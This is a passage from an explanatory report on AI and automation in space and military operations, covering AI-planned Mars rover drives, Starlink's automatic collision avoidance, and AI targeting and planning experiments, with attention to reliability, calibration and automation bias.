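Engineers then reviewed Claude's routes and made only minor changes. They split one route into shorter segments where it passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because pictures from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly. Since the engineers had better information, this correction is little evidence of whether people would have read the orbital pictures better than Claude did. Giving Claude the rover's pictures too might make such corrections unnecessary, but the engineers could then no longer check its routes against pictures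 it had not used.

During the drive, the rover's AutoNav software steered it around obstacles between the waypoints. AutoNav photographs the ground as the rover moves, builds a three-dimensional map and chooses a path. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternative paths AutoNav compared on 10 December. The software cannot plan far ahead because it has only images taken from the rover.

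| Check | Likely to catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's review of its route | Waypoints too close to a visible hazard | Anything the orbital pictures do not show |
| Digital twin | Commands the flight software cannot carry out | Ground that differs from the model |
| Engineers with ground-level pictures | Ripples and rocks that are unclear from orbit | Ground outside the pictures, or loose sand that looks firm |
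| AutoNav | Rocks and steep ground close to the rover | Soft ground with a smooth surface, dead ends further on |

Soft ground could pass all four, because pictures and height maps record the shape of the surface but not its strength. In 2009 the rover Spirit got stuck in soft soil, as Buntz (2026) notes in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. People had planned that route, so the danger isn't specific to AI.

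A rover can measure its way out of some of this risk by comparing how far it has moved with how far its wheels have turned:

slip = 1 − distance moved / distance the wheels rolled.

If a rover's wheels turn far enough to cover 10 metres but the rover moves only 4, the slip is 60 per cent. A rule to stop when slip passes a set limit keeps the rover from digging in deeper, but it takes effect only after the wheels have reached the sand.

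On Mars, unlike on Deep Space 1, people could check the AI's plan before it was used. Claude finished planning before the drive began, and its plan was a fixed text that people could read, simulate and change. The Remote Agent made new plans in flight, so its team could test only the program that would make them. However, Claude could not revise a route when the rover met something unexpected. A digital twin would also be no better than the 1999 test rigs at exposing a rare timing fault in the rover's own software.

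### What two drives can show

The drives showed that a language model can turn orbital pictures into valid rover commands, and that a rover can follow the resulting route. They provide almost no evidence of reliability. By the calculation applied to the X-62A's 21 flights, two successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78 per cent per drive at the 95 per cent confidence level. It would take 299 drives without a failure to show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of drives fail.

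Credit for the successes also goes to the whole system, including the engineers' changes and AutoNav. The two drives covered 456 metres, about 1 per cent of the 45 kilometres that Perseverance had driven by October 2026. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover used AutoNav for more than 90 per cent of its total distance, and for up to 412 metres in a single Martian day. Drives of this length were therefore not new for the rover, and mediocre waypoints might have worked too.

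JPL could gather more evidence without risking the rover by having Claude plan routes over ground that Perseverance has already crossed. Engineers could then count how often those routes enter places where the wheels slipped or AutoNav had to detour. This would still reveal little about places where human planners had refused to send the rover.

Engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route. However, some of the time people now spend planning also familiarises them with the terrain. If reviewers see dozens of routes that need only small changes, automation bias may lead them to check the next one less carefully, and they will also know the terrain less well.

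The method does not appear to have become routine. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) still described NASA as testing an AI tool for preparing routes, and JPL's October account refers to waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth".

### Language models in mission operations during 2026

Most other work from 2026 uses language models for more modest tasks than choosing a route. Operators have to search large volumes of technical documents, sometimes while handling an unexpected event. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) examines models that look up relevant documents before answering, and describes a use for them at the German Space Operations Center. Much of the material is too sensitive for a commercial cloud service, which limits the choice of model.

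In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026), Ho, Adang and colleagues from Stanford University, NASA Ames and other institutions used a language model to explain a conventional planner's plans for a simulated lunar rover. The rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach its goal. Each drilling takes 5.5 hours, which leaves about 7.5 hours for everything else, and driving speed is uncertain. The planner chooses the three sites and their order from ten candidates, which gives 720 possible sequences.

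Scientists can ask why a plan looks as it does, or what would happen if the rover started later. The model can rerun the planner under new conditions, but it cannot override the result. Its instructions require it to base every factual statement on the user's question or a tool's output.

In the tests, 90.9 per cent of the answers were faithful to the planner's output, nearly 65 per cent better than the same model without tools. If unfaithful answers occur independently, a scientist who asks ten questions has a 61 per cent chance of receiving at least one. The plan would be unaffected, but the scientist might approve or reject it for a wrong reason. Displaying the planner's figures beside each answer would make such errors easier to notice.

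Language models that do the planning themselves have made more basic mistakes. *AstroReason-Bench Exposes LLM Gaps in Space Planning* (Voss, 2026) reports on a January 2026 benchmark in which they did substantially worse than specialised programs at tasks such as scheduling ground stations. They lost track of constraints in long plans, struggled with large numbers of possible combinations, and departed from the laws of orbital motion. The scores are out of date because newer models have overtaken the ones tested, but even a high-scoring language model cannot guarantee, as a specialised program can, that its schedule meets every stated constraint.

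*Satellite Intelligence* (2026) therefore proposes that the language model suggest a sequence of actions and that conventional tools check it against the physics, preferably in a digital twin. The danger of each action would then determine whether flight software or human operators must approve it. Engineers must set these danger levels in advance, so that the model cannot itself classify an action as harmless.

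A manoeuvre can pass the physical check as safe and feasible and still not be what the operator wanted. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for planning how one spacecraft approaches another, addresses part of this problem. Its language model converts the operator's command into a partial specification that marks whatever the operator left open, and conventional planning modules fill in the timing and the path. The operator can read the specification to see which decisions came from the command and which the software still has to make.

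## Automatic collision avoidance between satellites

A planner such as the Remote Agent commands one spacecraft, but satellites also have to avoid objects that other people control or that nobody controls. Operators check for close approaches, called conjunctions, and move a satellite if the collision risk is too high. SpaceX has automated this decision for Starlink, its network of internet satellites, which made more than 207,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2026. The system has seldom failed to reduce a risk as intended, and when it has, the cause has usually been poor information about the other object.

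### How operators predict a collision

The US Space Force and other organisations track more than 36,000 objects larger than ten centimetres, according to D'Amico's *Space Safety and Sustainability*. When two predicted paths come close, a US military squadron sends the operators a conjunction data message with the expected time, positions and velocities, and the uncertainty of each. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020) reports that the European Space Agency (ESA) receives about three of these messages a day during the week before the encounter, and that the uncertainty usually shrinks from one to the next.

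Satellites pass each other so fast that their paths are almost straight during the encounter. If the position errors follow a bell curve with the same spread σ in every direction, the collision probability is roughly

P = R² / (2σ²) × e^(−d² / (2σ²)),

where R is the combined radius of the two objects and d is the predicted miss distance. Suppose R is 10 metres and d stays at 500 metres while tracking improves.

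| Uncertainty σ | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 1 in 83,000 |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 23,000 |
| 350 m | 1 in 6,800 |
| 100 m | 1 in 54 million |

As the uncertainty in the satellites' positions shrinks, the calculated probability of a collision rises at first and then falls sharply, although the predicted miss distance never changes. When the uncertainty is large, the satellites could be anywhere in a large region, so a low probability may only reflect poor data. A rising probability doesn't prove that they are on course to collide.

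Many operators move a satellite when the probability of a collision reaches 1 in 10,000. ESA's missions in low orbit use thresholds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. In the example, an operator who could wait for the data in the last row would not need to move the satellite, but ESA starts preparing a manoeuvre a few days ahead.

### Aeolus and Starlink 44

In late August 2019, US data showed that ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus might pass dangerously close to Starlink 44 at 11:02 UTC on 2 September. According to ESA (2019), its staff contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, and within a day SpaceX replied that it had no plan to act. The probability of a collision rose above 1 in 10,000 on Thursday evening. By Sunday it was about 1 in 1,000, and ESA decided to move Aeolus.

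Three thruster burns on Monday morning, about half an orbit before the encounter, raised Aeolus's path by 350 metres. A burn changes altitude most on the opposite side of the orbit, so changing the satellite's speed by about 10 centimetres per second was enough.

Seradata's *ESA moves its Aeolus spacecraft in "game of chicken"* (2019) reports that SpaceX blamed an internal email failure for the lack of coordination. SpaceX's first answer was defensible because the risk was still low, but the two teams did not discuss the encounter again as the risk rose. The failure was therefore in human communication. ESA's head of space safety, Holger Krag, said no one was at fault and called negotiation by email "archaic". SpaceX's refusal still helped ESA plan its manoeuvre, because ESA knew that Starlink 44 would stay on course.

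### Starlink's automatic system

NASA's *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* with SpaceX, announced in March 2021, outlines how Starlink satellites avoid collisions. SpaceX uploads conjunction messages to the satellites, and onboard software assesses the risk and carries out any manoeuvre.

SpaceX (2026) told the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses the network, that a satellite moves when the collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million. This threshold is more than 300 times stricter than the usual one, and SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance. In the example above, the probability alone would trigger a move in each of the first three rows, although better data would later show that the move was unnecessary.

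All this is rule-based automation that makes a calculation, applies a threshold and plans a manoeuvre. SpaceX's filing mentions no learned component, but it doesn't describe the software in enough detail to rule one out.

The 207,152 manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026 amount to about 36 a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* puts the twelve-month total at over 355,000, more than three times the figure for 2024. De Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, which raises the count even if traffic stays the same, so the increase does not measure how much more dangerous orbit has become.

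SpaceX also reports that satellites failed to reduce the risk as intended in 22 cases during the same six months, or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres.

| Cause, according to SpaceX | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites with inadequate predictions | 5 |
| Another operator's manoeuvring satellite, with an inaccurate or unpublished path | 2 |
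| Outage of the US website that distributes conjunction messages | 3 |

SpaceX attributes none of these to an error in its avoidance software. SpaceX made this classification itself, and few competitors publish comparable figures. The website outage is a potential common-cause failure, because operators who rely on the same source all lose their warnings at once. NASA's agreement with SpaceX provides for a backup way to deliver planned paths if the site goes down.

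### When either satellite may move

Aeolus could move safely because Starlink 44 held its course. Suppose instead that two satellites are heading for the same point, and each operator plans to climb 350 metres after checking that this clears the other's published path. Both satellites climb as planned and collide 350 metres above the original point.

This harmful interaction could happen in practice because the US squadron screens planned paths only every eight hours. Two operators who plan within the same cycle may each check their manoeuvre against a path that the other has already abandoned. Automation adds to the problem. Ted Muelhaupt of the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, told a 2021 workshop that satellites are effectively on "auto-drive" and that operators may not know when one moves, SpaceNews reported.

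A satellite that manoeuvres without notice can cause a close approach. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes an encounter in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and one whose operator did not share its planned path. Until five hours beforehand, the two were due to pass about 9,000 metres apart. The other satellite then manoeuvred, cutting the predicted distance to about 60 metres. Starlink's system planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour of detecting the change. The earlier risk estimate of zero would have been correct if both satellites had stayed on course. The probability formula accounts for errors in measuring an orbit but not for an operator's decision to change it.

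Newly launched satellites are another gap. On 12 December 2025, one of nine spacecraft launched by a Chinese Kinetica 1 rocket passed about 200 metres from Starlink-6079. *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* quotes Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president of Starlink engineering, as saying that nobody had coordinated with existing satellites, as far as the company knew. Jonathan's Space Report, a newsletter by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, reports that CAS Space, the launch company, replied that two days after launch is outside the period launch-risk predictions usually cover.

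Both statements can be true, because SpaceX's filing describes a gap of one day to several weeks between the end of launch screening and the time the US squadron has catalogued the new satellites. Three of the 22 cases above involved payloads from this launch. The problem was a missing step between two safety processes, and a better avoidance algorithm would have had no more data to work with.

### ESA's machine-learning competition

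Operators could avoid some unnecessary manoeuvres, and prepare earlier for necessary ones, if they could forecast how a collision risk estimate will change. In October 2019, ESA released data on 15,321 close approaches from 2015 to 2019 and invited teams to forecast these changes. For each test case, teams received the messages sent about the close approach at least two days beforehand, and had to predict the risk in the last message. Uriot and colleagues report that 96 teams took part over two months.

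The organisers counted a final risk of 1 in a million or more as high. They scored each entry by

score = mean squared error on high-risk events / F₂, with F₂ = 5pq / (4p + q).

Here p is the share of alarms that were correct and q is the share of high-risk events that the entry caught. F₂ gives more weight to q, because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. The error is measured on the logarithm of the risk, and a lower score is better.

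The simplest serious forecast repeats the latest estimate. Only 12 teams beat it.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | F₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest estimate repeated | 0.513 | 0.739 | 0.694 |
| First place | 0.407 | 0.733 | 0.556 |
| Second place | 0.437 | 0.765 | 0.571 |
| Third place, using neural networks | 0.441 | 0.753 | 0.585 |

The winning method scored 20 per cent better than repeating the latest estimate, but this overstates the practical gain. Its typical error on a high-risk event was a factor of about 4 instead of about 5, and it was slightly worse at separating high risks from low ones. It was also mostly a list of hand-set rules, such as raising any estimate just below the threshold. The same team's attempts with standard machine learning had scored between 0.83 and 1.0, worse than repeating the latest estimate.

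The team had also used trial and error on the test set to identify high-risk events. When Uriot and colleagues tried the team's rules on 505 random divisions of the data, the rules had an F₂ 14 per cent lower than that of the simple forecast. A learned model built from many small decision trees did better than the simple forecast, with an average F₂ of 0.607 against 0.600. This 1.3 per cent gain is small but statistically significant, and is stronger evidence for machine learning than the competition ranking.

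### Why rare dangers are hard to learn

Only 30 of the 15,321 events ended with a collision risk of 1 in 10,000 or more. A model that called every event safe would be right 99.8 per cent of the time but would miss all 30. Even a good model would raise many false alarms. If it caught 27 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other events, it would produce 153 false alarms, and only 15 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

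The organisers therefore lowered the threshold for high risk to 1 in a million, which gave 515 events. Only 216 of these had messages at suitable times, and 150 went into the test set, leaving 66 comparable examples for training. Avoidance manoeuvres had also removed some of the most dangerous cases from the data, since a satellite that moves away no longer has a high final risk.

The models also learned to predict the final estimate of collision risk, not actual collisions. Thirty events with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each add up to only 0.003 expected collisions, so the actual outcomes provide almost no information. A model that predicted the final estimate perfectly would still repeat any error in the uncertainties used to calculate it.

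The top ten teams all missed the same 11 of the 150 high-risk test events. In these cases the risk jumped from very low to very high in the last two days, with no visible trend beforehand. The measurements were also unusually uncertain. More frequent observations would probably help more than a better forecast made from the same messages.

SpaceX's Stargaze system detects passing objects about 30 million times a day using nearly 30,000 star trackers, the cameras that Starlink satellites carry to determine their orientation. SatNews' *SpaceX Expands 'Stargaze' Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026) reports that SpaceX opened the service to outside operators in August. SpaceX acknowledges that Stargaze does not track every object in the public radar catalogues.

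### How small risks add up

A threshold that is sensible for one satellite can be too lax for a fleet. If a fleet has 100,000 encounters and each leaves a risk of one in a million, the expected number of collisions is

100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1.

If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent. If the risk in each encounter were instead just under the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, the same fleet could expect about ten collisions. At Starlink's threshold, the expected number would be 0.03. Concorde's certifiers faced a similar problem when they had to divide one accident limit among many possible failures.

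These figures are not an estimate of Starlink's actual risk, because most encounters end far below the threshold and a manoeuvre can reduce the risk to almost nothing. SpaceX reports its manoeuvres but not the combined risk of the encounters in which its satellites do not move, which is needed to calculate the actual risk.

The calculated collision probability also depends on how accurately operators state the uncertainty in their satellites' positions. SpaceX complains that some operators understate it. In the earlier example, an operator that claims an uncertainty of 100 metres when the true figure is 350 makes a collision appear almost 8,000 times less likely than it is. The calculated probability would then be below even Starlink's threshold, and lowering the threshold would be a poor substitute for better data.

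### Sharing plans and deciding who moves

If operators publish their planned manoeuvres, each can check its own plan against where the others' satellites will be. SpaceX publishes the predicted paths of its Starlink satellites every hour and offers other operators a screening service that usually returns results in less than a minute. Faster screening shortens the period in which two operators can make conflicting plans, but does not eliminate it.

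The main objection is that this works only if other operators take part. Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*, points out that SpaceX's proposal depends on cooperation from its rivals. According to SpaceX, Chinese and Russian operators often share neither paths nor contact details, and some operators upload physically impossible orbits. Some close approaches are also deliberate. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) describes one in October 2026, made without the consent of the other satellite's operator. Sharing plans also does not help with debris, which accounted for 90 per cent of ESA's avoidance manoeuvres in 2019.

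Right-of-way rules deal with the danger that both satellites move. Under the 2021 agreement, NASA's spacecraft keep to their planned paths and Starlink satellites move around them. If NASA needs to change course at short notice, it tries to give SpaceX at least eight hours' warning. If a Starlink satellite cannot manoeuvre, for example because of a propulsion fault, NASA may have to move instead, so the rule is safe only if SpaceX reports such faults promptly.

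A rule between two organisations also doesn't cover encounters between either of them and a third. Satcat's *Rules of the Road*, part of a commercial coordination service, assigns responsibility according to how well each satellite can manoeuvre. Satcat assumes that satellites with automatic avoidance will move. When two such satellites approach each other, that assumption applies to both, so another rule is needed to determine which one moves. Airliners' collision avoidance systems coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

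SpaceX often divides responsibility for avoiding collisions by time when another operator's satellite crosses Starlink's orbits. The other satellite can move first, well before the encounter, and Starlink takes over as the encounter approaches. This keeps the two from manoeuvring at once and lets Starlink act if the first manoeuvre fails. The arrangement still requires a clear handover time and up-to-date tracking, or Starlink could respond to a path that the other satellite has already left.

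NASA and SpaceX have tested a more flexible arrangement with Starling, a group of experimental NASA satellites that navigate autonomously. NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility for one close approach through SpaceX's screening service, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. The test showed that two automated fleets can coordinate which satellite moves, but NASA and SpaceX had worked together on the service beforehand.

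### What people can still review

Human review could catch a conflict that the software has no rule for, such as contradictory messages from another operator. SpaceX argues that waiting for human approval might have prevented a timely response in the 9,000-metre case. But Starlink's system reacted within an hour of detecting the manoeuvre. If detection was as quick as SpaceX says, several hours remained, and a controller on duty could probably have approved the plan.

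The number of manoeuvres is a stronger argument against routine approval. Starlink made about 1,140 a day between December 2025 and May 2026. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take about 285 hours of work a day, or 36 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewers who saw hundreds of correct plans in a row would also be prone to automation bias. SpaceX could instead have people review only encounters with another manoeuvrable satellite whose operator has not confirmed which satellite will move. Its staff are already available around the clock to coordinate with other operators.

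## AI advice on targets and plans in air operations centres

An air operations centre is the headquarters where a military staff decides which aircraft will strike, scout, refuel and defend across a region. Unlike Starlink's software, which moves satellites by itself, AI in these centres normally only advises officers, who have to notice when the advice is wrong. One kind of software recognises objects, such as missile launchers, in sensor data. Another drafts alternative plans, called courses of action, that assign aircraft and weapons to an objective.

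The main attraction of AI advice is that it saves labour. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that with the Maven Smart System, 20 people in a US Army corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Maven began as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video.

### A recogniser that was confidently wrong

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that with the second sensor's data, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent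 of the time", but its confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data.

Here, a learned component failed under distribution shift. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change caused the failure. The TaxiNet team could identify shadows as a cause because it switched off only the shadows.

Both percentages are rough figures given in speech. Defense One cites no test report or sample size, and does not define "accurate". Military Times later described the 25 per cent figure as a result "in real conditions", but the original account is of an experiment, not a combat mission.

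Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, also reports that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, but fewer than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts identified 84 per cent correctly, but that is an overall figure, so it doesn't show how much bad weather would affect their accuracy. The runway detector that Chigot and colleagues trained on real daytime photographs in 2025 had a similar drop, scoring about a quarter as high at night as by day.

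More varied training images would help, but armed forces find them hard to get. Carmakers can send out more cars to film pedestrians, whereas an air force may have plenty of overhead pictures of a Russian or Chinese launcher but very few from any other angle. Developers therefore add artificial images, but, as with those from TaxiNet's simulator, these may not closely match real ones.

### What a confidence figure means

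A recogniser is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90 per cent of the identifications it makes with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. If Simpson's program gave that confidence every time, an analyst would have expected 10 errors in 100 identifications but got 75.

Many recognition networks calculate a raw score for each kind of object they know, then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

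confidence in object i = e^(score of i) / the sum of e^(score) over all known objects.

Scores of 5 for a launcher, 2 for a lorry and 1 for a bus give 94 per cent confidence in the launcher. The formula only compares the known objects with each other, so a fuel tanker at an unfamiliar angle could produce the same three scores, with no sign that the picture was unlike anything in the training set.

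Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing every score by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of test images. Dividing by 3 would cut the 94 per cent to 61 per cent. But a constant that suits oblique images may be wrong for overhead ones, so engineers have to check calibration in each set of conditions.

### Rare targets and false alerts

Even a recogniser that works as specified can produce mostly false alerts if its targets are rare. Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them launchers. The recogniser detects 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. It finds 9 launchers and raises 990 × 0.05, or about 50, false alerts. In general,

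share of alerts that are correct = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, the share of vehicles that really are launchers.

| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

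With 10 launchers, the recogniser classifies 95 per cent of all vehicles correctly, but 85 per cent of its alerts are wrong. An undefined "accuracy" figure like Simpson's is therefore ambiguous. If he meant the share of alerts that were correct, a recogniser with these error rates would score 25 per cent wherever 18 in 1,000 vehicles were launchers, even if the angle did not change.

Calibration can also fail when the base rate in use differs from the one in training. Suppose half of the training images showed launchers, as in the last row. The program would learn to give an alert 95 per cent confidence, but among the 1,000 vehicles with 10 launchers, only 15 per cent of alerts would be correct. Engineers can correct for this if they know the true base rate, but in war they usually have to guess it.

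A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 launchers and only 2 or 3 of the false alerts, so 77 per cent of the remaining alerts would be correct. The second sensor adds nothing if a decoy fools both, just as a second lidar adds nothing when the same rain causes errors in both.

### The first planning experiments

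In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas on software that helps battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft in combat. It calls the series DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Several companies and one military team each built a tool, usually within two weeks.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, describes the design of the first experiment. Battle managers worked through a simulated battle without help, then through a similar one with the new tools. Their decisions became seven times faster, and the software's errors were "on par with human error". The assisted round always came second, so the crews had already had some practice. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed, but it could have affected the number of mistakes. Having half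 the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of the tools from the effect of practice.

The second experiment, in July, covered choosing a weapon for each target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* again reports accuracy on par with people. The third, in September, covered whole courses of action, including refuelling, scouting and protection against air defences. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the clearest comparison of quality.

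| Experiment | People alone | With AI tools, or AI tools alone | Usable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, possible actions against an object | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster | Similar error rates |
| DASH 2, weapon for each target | About 16 minutes | Under 10 seconds | Similar accuracy; 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH 3, complete courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

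### Officers' conflicting accounts

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second DASH experiment, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, a rate 400 times as high. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the team behind DASH, was more cautious than the official account, saying the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

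His example was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Infrared seekers detect heat, which cloud can block. The aircraft, weapon and target might all be suitable, but the plan would still fail. Breaking Defense points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

Claude said that two weeks were too short to build in all the checks, which suggests that these errors had a more ordinary cause than a language model's hallucinations. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* groups the two together. The goal the developers gave the software apparently left out a condition that an experienced planner takes for granted, much as the AlphaDogfight rewards left out a safe distance. The published accounts do not describe how each tool worked, so it is unclear whether the omission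 was in hand-written rules, training data or the information supplied to the tool.

Claude's account and the official one can both be true. Software can be as accurate as people and still produce many bad plans if people also make many mistakes, and in the third experiment more than half of the human plans were unusable. But software produces bad plans in much larger numbers. Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30 per cent were invalid, the rate Henley gives for one tool, staff would have to reject about 90 bad options for each problem. Producing more options therefore helps only if the software also ranks them well.

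For that tool, the Air Force says one change to the algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid outputs from 70 to more than 90 per cent. This estimate needs a new test on problems the developers have not seen.

### What the 97 per cent measures

In the third experiment, the best tool was about twice as likely as people to produce a usable plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed several reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

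The organisers deliberately gave the human planners unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most had trained for air operations but also had to deal with ships, satellites and electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of background, and they forgot parts of it under pressure. The 48 per cent is therefore not the success rate of experienced staff doing their usual work.

The best tool also had help from its developers, who had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the information changed. The tool was also singled out as the best of several after the results were known, so luck is likely to have raised its score, which would probably fall somewhat on a new set of problems.

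The experiment did not fully test the weakness Claude had described. The simulation could not represent weather properly, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This tested whether a tool could replan around a closed airfield, but not whether it could identify which weapons fail in cloud.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Drafting a course of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 13 right only about 67 per cent of the time (0.97^13).

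In May 2026, the Air Force began linking AI tools that handle different planning steps. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) describes an experiment in which one tool proposed actions against a target, another ranked the weapons for those actions, and a third built the full plan. One captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way, and the early trends he mentioned concerned speed and the number of options (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

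A later DASH experiment added rules of engagement that changed during the battle. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems are more realistic, but evaluators will find it harder to agree on which plans are usable.

### Automation bias and the Patriot shoot-downs

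Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice without checking it enough, or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. Busy people have good reason to rely on a machine that has usually been right, so the bias need not come from laziness.

The best-known military case is that of the Patriot, an American air defence system that used hand-written rules and had no learned component. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

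The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The battery also lacked communications that could have given its crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have made the software reclassify it.

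A person approved the shot at the Tornado, but had little time and almost no independent information. The error was also more likely because friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance, noted that coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot units. With that many flights, even a very small rate of misclassification could lead to a shoot-down.

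People can also trust a machine too little. The War Zone mentions a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would endanger him. But raising trust is useful only when the machine is reliable enough to justify it. In the third DASH experiment, one officer said that seeing "80% solutions" from the software had increased her trust in it. A test should also measure whether users reject bad plans more often than good ones, because users who trust the software more may accept more of both.

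### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, an American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children, according to Michigan Public (2026). No official inquiry has publicly established that AI played a part.

The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reports that a preliminary inquiry traced the strike to outdated target data. Investigators did not yet know how the data had reached Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Lawmakers said that the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had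 held on to it, according to Egypt Independent (2026). In September, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, attributed the description quoted in its title to officials involved in the investigation.

CSET cites media reports that Maven helped sustain the pace of targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The reports are not evidence that AI selected or prioritised the school, though they make it reasonable to ask whether it did.

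If outdated data was the cause, human approval failed for a reason that has little to do with AI. The New York Times notes that many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data. Ten people who check a target against the same outdated record provide little more protection than one, because the same error would mislead them all. A recogniser might not have helped either, since it could identify a building correctly without detecting that its use had changed.

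AI might still help reviewers find such errors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains that lists of protected sites go out of date. Recent photographs, phone locations and aid workers' reports could show what has changed, but there is too much material to search by hand in time. Software that searches it for reasons not to strike would give reviewers more information. If software only proposes targets faster, reviewers have less time to look for that information themselves.

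### Testing the software and its users together

The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI, and each project improvised its own. The service also lacked a standard way to measure how well people and AI work together.

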